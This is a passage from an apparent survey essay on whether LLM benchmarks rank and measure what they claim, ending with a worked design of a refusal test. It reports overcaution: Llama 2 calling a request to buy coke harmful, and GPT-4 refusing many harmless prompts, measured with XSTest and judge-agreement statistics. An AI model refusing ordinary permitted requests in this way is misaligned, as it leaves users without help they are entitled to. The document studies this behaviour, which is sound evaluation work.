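Two benchmarks typically ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

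The fine-tuning might have created this agreement instead of revealing it, so Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. Among models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ = 0.78). The models therefore seem to have differed in some general quality before fine-tuning, and that quality rises with the computing power used to train them. Knowing this general quality helps someone choose a model to adapt, but it is less useful to someone interested in medicine in particular, because a medical benchmark provides little information specific to medicine if it ranks models almost exactly as a grammar benchmark does.

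The method also has practical limits. Fine-tuning costs money, many newer benchmarks have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) works around the missing data by replacing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning at test time. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, closer together. However, evaluators still need a model they can train.

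### Combining many tasks into one ranking

Evaluators test language models on dozens of tasks and usually want one overall ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the ranking as an election with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others, including HELM (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*), use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins.

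Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule of this second kind can have every desirable property. For benchmarks, a model that beats another on every task should rank above it overall, no single task should decide the whole ranking, and the order of two models should depend only on how those two compare on each task. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet all three requirements for every possible set of results. Win rates violate the last one, as this invented example shows.

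| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Task 2 | 88% | 78% | 45% |
| Task 3 | 86% | 76% | 50% |
| Task 4 | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Task 5 | 58% | 68% | 63% |
| Average score | 76.4% | 74.4% | 52.6% |
| Win rate, A and B only | 60% | 40% | |
| Win rate, all three | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Suppose model A leads model B because it beats B on three of five tasks. A much weaker model, C, then joins the comparison. B beats C on all five tasks, but A beats C on only three, so B moves into first place although neither A nor B has changed.

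Averages avoid this problem, because C cannot affect anyone else's average. But label noise can change the ranking by average without changing the order on any single task. Suppose that half the labels in tasks 1 to 3 become random. A's lead on each of those tasks shrinks from ten points to five, while B keeps its ten-point lead on tasks 4 and 5. B's average is now one point higher than A's, because the noise has reduced the weight of the first three tasks.

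Zhang and Hardt searched real benchmarks for the label noise and added models that would disrupt rankings most. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks rank models very differently, label noise could move a model 86% of the way through a ranking of 100. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, it could move a model 33% of the way. Adding weaker models also reordered the leaders in HELM, and in more than half of the win-rate benchmarks it could move a leading model at least half the possible distance. Rankings were generally less stable when the tasks' rankings differed more. These are worst cases, and an ordinary new entry or a few bad labels would rarely have effects this large.

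The theorem also covers combinations of rankings that may never occur. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) builds on this point and cites "single-peaked" results in HELM's version of MMLU. Results are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one order such that, on every task, performance falls away on both sides of the best model. The example above is single-peaked in the order A, B, C. In such cases, evaluators can rank models by comparing each pair and counting which model wins on more tasks. A beats B by three tasks to two, whether or not C is included.

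### When an order is not enough

Two tests can rank models the same way because they share a fault, as two coding benchmarks drawn from the same tutorial site might. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the ranking when they differ in ways that could have changed it. ImageNot is therefore more convincing than another copy of ImageNet, but both datasets use web images, so their agreement could partly reflect that shared source.

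Even a correct ranking may not be enough to make a decision. Suppose a hospital can accept a system that misses at most 2% of tumours, and the two on offer miss 8% and 12%. The hospital learns which is better, but it should buy neither. Similarly, a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what the model can do, not just that a rival's model is more dangerous. The best networks ranked in the same order on ImageNot and ImageNet, but judging by one dataset they fail half the time, and judging by the other they fail about one time in seven.

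Hardt and his colleagues accept much of this. Salaudeen and Hardt say that accuracy still matters on a carefully designed dataset, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing models as they are to judge whether they are ready for use. The case for rankings is strongest in research, where the aim is to choose the better of two methods. But Hardt observes that technology executives now quote their MMLU scores to shareholders.

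## The view that a benchmark must be shown to measure its construct

People who come to benchmarks from psychological testing start from the premise that a test can be fresh, representative and long enough and still measure something other than what it is named for. An executive who quotes a model's MMLU score to shareholders is making a claim about how much the model knows, and a reliable ranking does not make that claim true.

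Suppose an organiser publishes 1,000 new four-option multiple-choice questions every month under the name "legal reasoning". The writers tend to add qualifications to the right answer, so it is the longest option 60% of the time. A program that always picks the longest option will score about 60%, give or take three points, every month. No question has leaked, and nobody has tuned the program to a particular set. The score accurately estimates how the program would do on further questions from these writers, but the program uses no knowledge of law.

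Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of construct validity and asks which suits language models.

### A network of laws

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses tests for which there is no perfect measure to check them against. An examiner can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, for example, but has no such standard for an anxiety test. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, some of which connect it to things people can observe and others to further constructs. They called this system of laws a nomological network and required at least some of the laws to involve observations.

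Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations with class and career aims make ambition a less likely explanation. Psychologists now call agreement between related measures convergent evidence, and lack of agreement between unrelated measures discriminant evidence.

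Correlations can sometimes bound how much of a score comes from the construct. Suppose someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variance that two measures share, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant proportion is 0.60² = 36%. The relevant proportion then lies between 36% and 84%. Cronbach and Meehl preferred giving a range like this to saying that the test "is valid".

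When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed, and the failure alone does not show which. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise the theory, as long as they then test the revision on new data.

Another of their examples applies almost unchanged to machine learning. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, the test is a reasonable measure of intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. Fine-tuning a model on problems that resemble a benchmark is a kind of coaching, so the benchmark can be checked in the same way, by seeing whether the model also gets better at related work outside it.

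### An argument from scores to their use

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who both worked at the Educational Testing Service, made this idea central to their work. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick rejected the traditional division of validity into separate types and proposed a single concept that covers both what scores mean and the social consequences of using them.

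In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane proposed that researchers write down the claim they want to make and every inference and assumption that connects the test responses to it. They then check whether the argument is complete and coherent and its assumptions plausible. For the monthly law test, the claim "this program will get about 60% next month" needs only statistical assumptions, and the scores support it well. The claim "this program can reason about law" also assumes that the questions require legal reasoning, and the longest-option trick disproves that assumption.

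The American professional standards for testing take a similar position. Their definition, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), ties validity to the "proposed uses of tests".

Freiesleben objects that this approach gives little help in working out what a construct is. A researcher can list the assumptions behind "this model has good moral judgement" without knowing clearly what moral judgement would be in a model. Freiesleben notes that Kane himself accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

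### A construct that exists and causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough on this account. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are correlated because both depend on the same electrical discharge and its distance, but a microphone does not measure light. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the answers. Doing this for the longest-option program would immediately show that it chooses answers by their length.

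Borsboom and his colleagues object that psychology's nomological networks are too loose to identify a single attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many other attributes fit the description equally well. In *The end of construct validity* (2009), Borsboom and other colleagues attacked the idea that validity belongs to interpretations. Their example is phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed was released by burning. If validity depends on the evidence available at the time, measures of phlogiston were valid in the 17th century and became invalid when chemists refuted the theory, which Borsboom and his colleagues find absurd.

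A follower of Kane could answer that support for a claim does change as evidence comes in, and that only calling this support "valid" is odd. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) distinguishes whether a measure captures its construct from whether the construct is legitimate. Phlogiston, for example, was not a legitimate construct, so better instruments would not have helped to measure it.

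Freiesleben defends the network account for language models. Psychologists' networks are thin partly because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas it is easy to run one model on many benchmarks. He also thinks the causal account sets too high a standard. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, beyond behaving as if it did. Researchers who study models' internal workings have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, but nothing as broad as reasoning.

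That last objection seems weaker than Freiesleben suggests. Researchers can retrain a model, disable parts of it or change its inputs, and see what happens to the score. For instance, they could rewrite the law questions so that all the options have the same length. Such experiments can rule out other explanations for a high score before anyone settles whether reasoning exists inside a model.

The accounts also overlap. Ramminger and Jacobs point out in *Primacy of theory* that Cronbach and Meehl, like Borsboom and colleagues, treat validity as a criterion for successful measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, since the first concerns what validity is and the second how to find evidence for it.

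### From ImageNet to image classification

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's method to benchmarks. They break a broad claim into smaller inferences and list conditions that would justify each one. Like Kane, they compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can invalidate the conclusion even if the others hold.

| Inference | What it connects | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
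| Generalization | Score on the test items → expected error on the population behind them | Items independent of the model; independent draws from one population; enough items |
| Extrapolation | Expected error on one benchmark → error on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores are informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | Error across benchmarks → error on the task as people understand it | The benchmark captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success |
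| Decision | Performance on the task → a rule for acting on it | The rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

Proponents of this view use ImageNet as their main example. The lowest error rate in its annual challenge fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many people took this as progress in image classification generally.

The generalization inference is fairly well supported. With about 100 test images per class, sampling error is small. Years of reusing the test set could have inflated the scores, but the test set rebuilt by Recht and colleagues shows little sign of this.

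Rankings extrapolate much better than scores. Rankings held on ImageNot, whereas even small changes to an image can lower scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the claim to rankings. Fang and colleagues' flat results on eye scans and other specialist images suggest limiting it further, to images like those on the web.

Conceptualization depends more on argument. ImageNet's creators chose the 1,000 classes for the ImageNet challenge mostly at random from more than 5,000, and later added 90 dog breeds to make the task harder. They gave each image one label, although roughly 20% of the images have several plausible ones. To compensate, they counted a model as correct if the label was among its five guesses.

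Under this rule, if a picture of a dog in a street is labeled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A model that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, although most people would say it had done better because all five guesses are plausible. An error rate of 3.57% therefore measures performance under a rule that only roughly matches what people mean by classifying an image.

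New test sets are mainly useful for testing the first two inferences. Images collected in the same way as the originals test generalization, and images from elsewhere test extrapolation. A new set that uses the five-guess rule still has the problem with that rule. Relabelling revealed more about this problem than new images could have. When experts allowed several labels per image, the differences between models shrank.

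Building a new test set can still raise questions about the concept it is meant to measure. Recht and colleagues had to decide how strongly labellers should agree on an image, which is partly a decision about what counts as a clear example of a class. Law questions from different writers might reveal that a model is choosing the longest option, unless those writers also tend to make the correct option the longest.

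ImageNet is of little use for studying decisions, so Freiesleben and Zezulka consider other cases. Energy companies, for example, use weather models to plan when to run backup power stations, and the forecast that is most accurate on average may not be the one that avoids the most expensive mistakes.

They also say that, before any decision, some claims need an inference from how well existing models do to how well any model could do. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from survey data. The best score for school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. That score may reflect the limits of the data rather than any inherent unpredictability in teenagers' lives. The organisers had data on only 4,242 families, with 12,942 features, and interviews later turned up influences that the survey had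 missed. One girl, for example, did better than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family.

### Whether any benchmark can measure general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger claim that no dataset can measure general ability. Its title comes from a *Sesame Street* book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary, including one devoted to carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

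One of the main examples Raji and colleagues use is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and data formats. Raji and colleagues count two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference, all in English. None of the tasks covers pragmatics, the way context affects what people mean.

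ImageNet has similar gaps. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images with a known location came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. Image searches in Hindi would have returned very different pictures, even for ordinary words such as "spice". Raji and colleagues argue that expanding these benchmarks would not solve the problem.

Raji and colleagues also worry about how people use benchmark results. In 2021 Microsoft called its DeBERTa model's win over the human baseline on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI". Averaging scores across tasks can also hide whether a model is accurate enough for any one of them. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might need 99%.

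Every test is finite, but a finite test can measure a broad ability if it samples at random from a defined population. An examiner can estimate how well someone spells the 20,000 words in a dictionary by testing 50 of them chosen at random. Nobody has a comparable list for language understanding, so GLUE's creators had none to sample from. The lack of such a list is the strongest part of the argument, and it leaves room for narrower claims. Raji and colleagues themselves support benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks", such as transcribing speech in a particular setting.

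A psychologist might still defend a general claim by noting that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers infer a general factor from this pattern without sampling every kind of intellectual task. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validation for cases in which nobody accepts a criterion or a list of content as adequate. Raji and colleagues do not rule out this argument, but it requires a theory of how abilities are related, and they found no such theory behind the choice of tasks in GLUE or ImageNet.

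### Borrowing a theory of human ability

Freiesleben proposes starting with an existing theory, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework in its field. The theory arranges these abilities in three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among the broad abilities.

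A benchmark for reasoning would then combine scores on several narrow tasks, weighted according to the theory. Researchers would expect its scores to rise with scores on working memory and to be unrelated to scores on emotional intelligence. If the results differed, they would have to reconsider the benchmark or the theory.

Freiesleben starts with people partly for a linguistic reason. Someone who hears that a model is good at reasoning will probably expect it to have the abilities that usually accompany reasoning in a person. A benchmark built around the human theory makes these expectations explicit, so researchers can test them.

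The theory may well not hold for language models. Freiesleben acknowledges that it describes human minds, and he cites research suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The theory is also based on correlations across people, while models differ in size and training data. The single factor behind most of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark scores could therefore reflect how much developers spent on training, and its resemblance to the human general factor could be only statistical.

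Giving models existing human tests is even riskier, because questions from well-known intelligence tests may be in the training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with critics that researchers should not simply reuse tests designed for people, but they think the methods for validating those tests can also be used for models. This seems right, because checking whether scores on two reasoning tests correlate more with each other than with scores on a vocabulary test does not assume that models think like people.

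It is harder to decide what to do when the theory and the results conflict. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable advice, but researchers who keep adjusting benchmarks until the expected correlations appear will never find out whether the theory fits models. To avoid this, they could apply Cronbach and Meehl's rule about new data by revising their benchmarks using one group of models and then testing the predicted correlations on models not used in the revision.

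Freiesleben accepts that the network for models may eventually differ from the human one. If it does, "reasoning" will mean something different for models, and the original reason for borrowing the human theory will be much weaker.

### Whether consequences are part of validity

A test might measure what it should and still do harm when people use it. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, Messick (1979) treated whether a test measures a characteristic as a scientific question, and whether to use it for a particular purpose as an ethical one that depends on the likely social consequences. He later brought both questions under the single concept of validity, and *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use* (1998) treats the consequences of testing as validity evidence.

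Borsboom and Wijsen (2017) mock writers who talk about identifying "adverse social consequences" as though these were subatomic particles waiting to be discovered. On the causal account, consequences have no bearing on validity, since a thermometer measures temperature whatever people do with the reading. Freiesleben objects on more practical grounds that if validity includes ethics, it becomes hard to say when anyone has established it.

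Kane takes a position in between. Bad consequences can make a use of scores unacceptable without necessarily invalidating the interpretation behind it, and a sound interpretation does not justify every use. A benchmark might measure coding ability well and still be a poor basis for deciding which programmers to dismiss.

Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane and add that the consequences of a wrong conclusion should affect how much evidence people demand. Officials who wrongly conclude that life outcomes are unpredictable may give up on policies that would have helped, while those who wrongly conclude that outcomes are predictable may deny help to people whom an algorithm has misjudged.

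Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "validity", but some consequences of testing also change what a score means. School tests influence what teachers teach, and Raji and colleagues describe how chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching through possible moves and neglect other approaches. Once customers and shareholders follow a benchmark, developers have a reason to train for it. Their models may then improve on its tasks without improving much at anything else, like the pupils whose coaching raised only their test scores. Evidence that the benchmark measured its construct in last year's models may therefore not hold for this year's.

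## How to build an evaluation set from a construct

Benchmark designers often find a convenient set of questions before naming the ability it tests. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend starting from the construct, as social scientists do when they measure something like democracy. The table applies the four levels of their framework to an invented test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

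| Level | What it is | In the refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | All the ways a chatbot can be too permissive or too cautious |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | Two rates: harmful requests carried out, and harmless requests refused |
| Measurement instruments | The materials and procedures that produce the numbers | Test items, guidelines for raters, an AI judge, a rule for adding up |
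| Measurements | The numbers | "It carried out 6% of the harmful requests and refused 9% of the harmless ones" |

Designers move from one level to the next by writing the definition (systematization), building the instruments (operationalization) and running them (application). They then check whether the numbers fit the definition and whether the definition fits what people meant, a step Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. In their view, machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. A written definition also lets more people take part, since a policymaker or a user can challenge a definition much more easily than scoring code.

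Meta's Llama 2 had this problem in 2023, when it called a request for where to buy a can of coke harmful and illegal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Many of the details below come from that test.

### Defining the construct and its limits

"Safe behaviour" is too vague to test. The designers might narrow it to selective refusal, meaning that the chatbot refuses a request if carrying it out would materially help someone cause serious harm, and otherwise carries it out. They then choose to measure the share of harmful requests that the chatbot carries out and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Wallach and colleagues call these variables indicators.

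The definition should also specify whether and how to combine the indicators. In this case they should be kept separate, because very different behaviors can produce the same average. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a chatbot that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing both average 50%. A chatbot that correctly handles 95% of the harmful requests and 55% of the harmless ones has the same average as one that correctly handles 75% of each, although users would find the first far more annoying.

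People will disagree about some cases, such as a tenant asking for help getting round an absurd building rule. The test in *Blind Refusal* (2026) penalizes a model for refusing to help people evade unjust or absurd rules, but a cautious company might want its chatbot to refuse. The designers have to state in the definition whether such a refusal counts as a failure, or each item writer will decide differently.

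They also need to state what the test leaves out. It covers single messages in English, with no images, no attempts to trick the chatbot, and no long conversations in which a harmful purpose emerges gradually. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on single exchanges, but only 34% specified which risks they covered or excluded.

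### Dividing the construct into parts

A list of subjects is the obvious way to divide harmful requests. It is not enough for the harmless ones, because a chatbot can misread them for different reasons. Some of XSTest's ten types of safe prompt share vocabulary with dangerous requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Others ask about a sensitive subject for an ordinary reason, such as what armed robbery is. A plan for 400 items could look like this:

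| Content area | Harmful requests | Harmless, with alarming wording | Harmless, on a sensitive subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and weapons | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Theft and fraud | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Illegal drugs | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Privacy | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Hate and harassment | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The number of requests in each group limits what the designers can later claim about that group. If the chatbot refuses 10% of the harmless requests, the margin of error is about 4 points for all 200, 9 points for the 40 in one area, and 13 points for the 20 in one cell. XSTest has 25 prompts of each type, and GPT-4 fully refused 13 of the 25 about the private details of fictional characters. That 52% refusal rate has a margin of error of about 20 points.

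Equal counts are good for finding weak spots, but they do not reflect how often people make each kind of request. Suppose the chatbot wrongly refuses 22% of harmless privacy requests and 2% of harmless requests in each of the other four areas. The plain average is 6%. If privacy accounts for 60% of the harmless requests users make in these areas, the chatbot will wrongly refuse 14% of those requests overall. The designers can keep the equal counts and weight the results by actual use afterwards.

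Yu and colleagues estimate exposure to unrefused harmful requests by multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common such content is in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Although these rates are close, the estimated exposure was about six times higher for hate and toxicity. The estimate assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble the conversations used to measure how common the content is.

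### Specifying the task space and sampling from it

Each cell in the table needs a description of the requests that belong in it, including who might be asking, how long the request is and what kind of help the person wants. Wallach and colleagues stress that designers must also choose a population to sample from. Ordinary users' requests help estimate what a typical user will experience, while requests from people trying to misuse the system are more useful for finding weaknesses to fix.

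If the chatbot is already in use, the designers can draw requests at random from its logs and sort them into cells until each cell is full. A new chatbot has no logs, and another chatbot's logs are an imperfect substitute because what users type depends partly on the replies they have just received.

Röttger and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, with help from dictionaries and GPT-4. They varied the vocabulary and sentence structure within each type, and never tested the same double meaning twice. The set is varied, but like GSM8K it represents only what its writers might produce. A sensible compromise would be to sample the harmless requests from logs where possible and write the rarer harmful ones by hand.

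Convenient sources can introduce unintended patterns into an evaluation set. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems will not predict how it handles larger numbers.

Filtering prompts can select for something other than the intended construct. HarmEval, a safety benchmark, includes only prompts that an automatic classifier rated as highly toxic. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that this selected for offensive wording instead of clear-cut requests. When they applied several benchmarks' scoring procedures to the same responses, the procedures disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts.

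### Missing content and irrelevant demands

Designers can leave out part of the construct or introduce demands unrelated to it. Psychologists call these faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance.

A refusal test made up only of harmless requests would have the first fault, since a chatbot that helped with everything would get a perfect score. An early Mistral model would have come close, as it fully or partly refused only four of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, but it also complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested. Röttger and colleagues found this because they had slightly edited the safe prompts to create unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person instead of a Python process.

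The general way to check for missing content is to have the items reviewed by people who know the subject and did not write them. The designers give these reviewers the definition and the items in random order, and ask which part of the definition each item tests. The answers show which parts have few or no items. The reviewers should also look for gaps in the definition itself, which counting items would not find. In an example from Wallach and colleagues, people with disabilities who review a test for demeaning text might point out that its definition omits the habit of calling them "inspirational".

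Output format is a common irrelevant demand. Suppose a chatbot must answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the scoring program counts any badly formatted answer as a refusal. If the chatbot helps with 95% of harmless requests but gets the format right only 90% of the time, its score will be about 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Its measured refusal rate will therefore be about 14.5%, almost three times the true rate of 5%.

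To detect this, the designers can test the format rule alone by asking for the capital of France in the same format. If the chatbot fails 10% of the time on that question too, the format is the problem. They can also run the original requests with and without the format rule and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately and allowing retries. For GSM8K, where arithmetic slips can hide sound reasoning, they suggest letting a model give its answer as an expression that the scoring program evaluates.

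### Choosing a scoring rule

A scoring rule has to cover answers that are neither a plain yes nor a plain no. Röttger and colleagues used three categories: full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes replies that refuse and then answer anyway. On prompts with figures of speech, such as "killing time", Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 12% and partly refused another 68%. Its refusal rate is therefore 12% or 80%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

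The rule can also change which construct the test measures. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate, which suits a test of willingness. StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, also scores how specific and convincing the answer is, which is closer to measuring danger. A weak model that readily gives useless instructions for a crime would do badly under the first rule but fairly well under the second.

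Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much such choices matter. They took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies, collected 13 open models' responses to each benchmark's prompts, and scored all the responses with all five scoring procedures. Because every procedure judged the same responses, differences between them could not come from the models. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the average share of unsafe responses was:

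| Scoring procedure | Responses counted as unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions (almost any answer counts) | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench (requires specific harmful details) | about 12% |

Across the experiment, changing the scoring procedure typically moved a model's score more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099). This held for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. But rates for identical responses ranged from 12% to 97% depending on how they were scored, so a reported rate is nearly meaningless without the scoring rule.

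### Checking the scores against human judgment

Designers usually check an automatic judge against human raters, so the raters must first agree with each other. Two or more people label the same responses separately, using written guidelines with examples and counterexamples. They then discuss their disagreements and settle on final labels, which the designers compare with the judge's labels.

Raw agreement can be misleading. If 95 of 100 responses are not refusals, a judge that always answers "not a refusal" agrees with people 95% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

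$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both raters kept their overall rates but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so the judge that never detects a refusal gets 0.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three people and a panel of three automatic judges labelled the same 50 responses. A majority vote within each group decided its label for each response.

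| | People: refusal | People: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges: refusal | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Judges: not a refusal | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agreed on 45 of 50 responses, so $p_o$ is 0.90. The judges labelled 50% as refusals and the people 40%, which gives

$$p_e = (0.5 \times 0.4) + (0.5 \times 0.6) = 0.50 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

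That is good agreement, but in all five disagreements the judges counted a refusal where people did not. The judges therefore report a refusal rate of 50% where people find 40%, and kappa does not show this. In the chatbot test, the same tendency would make the chatbot look safer on harmful requests and more annoying on harmless ones, so designers should check the judge separately on each half of the test and look at the direction of its errors. People were split two to one on all five responses, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

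Leaving out responses on which annotators disagree makes a judge look better. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained classifier called WildGuard matched human labels on 96.3% of the XSTest responses on which annotators agreed (κ = 0.93). A program that searched for stock phrases matched 90.0% (κ = 0.80). When the disputed responses were included with majority labels, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%.

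A judge can also be good at one question and poor at another. *Blind Refusal* compared an AI judge with two reviewers on 200 cases. Kappa was 0.89 and 0.93 for whether a response helped, deflected or refused, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for whether the response engaged with the problem and whether the request involved harm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, an AI judge matched 95 of 100 human labels on whether a model had complied (κ = 0.857). Two of the researchers had made those labels and agreed perfectly on that question. People who helped write a definition probably agree about it more readily than strangers would, so a few outside raters would make a stronger check.

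Replacing people with several AI models does not solve the problem. In *RefusalBench* (2025), four models checked altered test questions, and on one dataset their pairwise kappas ranged from 0.06 to 0.44. On another dataset, one model approved almost everything, so no meaningful kappa could be calculated for it.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, notes that Cohen's kappa works only for two fixed raters who both label every item. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters, provided each item gets the same number of ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales. Caban's own proposed minimums for alpha are 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system can be deployed.

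### Piloting, revising and limiting the claims

A pilot tests the items and the guidelines before the real scoring begins. The designers might try ten requests from each content area on several chatbots, have people label the responses, and read every disagreement. *Blind Refusal* had two reviewers assess 100 pilot cases for realism and other qualities. Each reviewer passed about five in six cases, and the paper used their comments to write an automatic filter for the final set of 1,290.

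Revising an evaluation set can bias it if the changes depend on which models score well. For example, a company could delete every item its own chatbot fails, describe this as quality control, and end up with a test that favors the chatbot. As when revising a theory, designers should use models that will not be in the final comparison. They should also record the reason for each deletion, and then make no further changes to the items or scoring rule.

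The designers can then check the test against something they already know. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three "abliterated" models, altered to remove most of their tendency to refuse. Two of the three stayed among the four least safe models in every ranking they compared. If such a model did not score higher for compliance than the original on the chatbot test, the designers would have good reason to distrust the test.

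AI judges need rechecking as models change, because newer models may hedge or explain their refusals in ways that an older judge misreads. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that developers publish the judge's version, instructions and the threshold along with the scores.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) advises evaluators to decide whether a claim concerns a construct or a directly measurable criterion, and then to state the claim explicitly. The chatbot's results would support the claim that it refused 94% of 200 single-message harmful requests in English, give or take about three points, under the published scoring rule. The claim that the chatbot is safe goes much further than these results, since the test included no long conversations, other languages or attempts to trick the chatbot.

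### What Bean and colleagues found in 445 benchmarks

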